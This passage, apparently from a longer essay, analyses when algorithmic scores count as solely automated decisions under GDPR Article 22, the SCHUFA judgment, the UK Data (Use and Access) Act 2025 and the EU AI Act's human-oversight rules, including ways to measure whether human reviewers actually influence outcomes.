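Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with no person taking part, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. A company that only calculates scores could argue that the bank or landlord using them makes the decision.

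The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the scoring company would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

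"Draws strongly" sounds like a test of influence. The evidence before the court came closer to showing adherence, because the German judges had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Adherence and influence can differ here, as they did in Dane County, since a bank might refuse most people with low scores because their incomes are also too low. To show influence, a claimant would need evidence such as a jump in refusals at the cut-off.

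The court's test has one advantage over an overall adherence rate, because it allows for output that binds in only one direction. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still carefully examine people with high scores. ICE's tool would be a clear American parallel, since officers followed it almost every time it recommended detention but less than half the time it recommended release. The judgment sets no percentage, so lower courts have to decide how much reliance is "strong".

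### What counts as human involvement

Companies can try to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. European data-protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that a token approval isn't enough. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

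The guidelines concern the employee's influence on decisions, not the algorithm's. We can measure her influence by comparing the actual decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. Suppose she and the algorithm would independently agree in 90 of 100 cases. If she gives way in the other 10, the algorithm has changed 10 decisions and she has changed none. If she keeps her own answer in all 10, she has changed 10 and the algorithm none. Adherence is 100 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so a regulator who saw only those rates might see little difference between the two.

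An employee who changes nothing may also be doing her job properly. If the algorithm is right in all 100 cases, she should approve all 100. A regulator could insert a few files with obvious errors and check whether she notices them. Maryland's miscalculated worksheets were an accidental test of this kind.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts a similar idea. It replaces the British version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also loosens the old restriction by allowing organisations to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond, and provide a person to review the decision on request.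 Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

In Britain, whether a person is meaningfully involved in a decision therefore often determines which safeguards a hospital or lender must provide, not whether it may use the algorithm. When review is available on request, the original output stands unless someone asks for a review. If 2 people in 1,000 ask, which is the rate of appeals alleged in the complaint against UnitedHealth, the output stands in the other 998 cases, however careful the reviewers are.

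The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, migration and credit, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse an output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. ICE's officers could also reverse the tool's output, and the form had a box for their reasons. An inspector checking whether employees can use such a power in practice would have to ask how many overrides a supervisor later reversed and what happened to the employees who made them. Setting a minimum override rate would not help, because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice.
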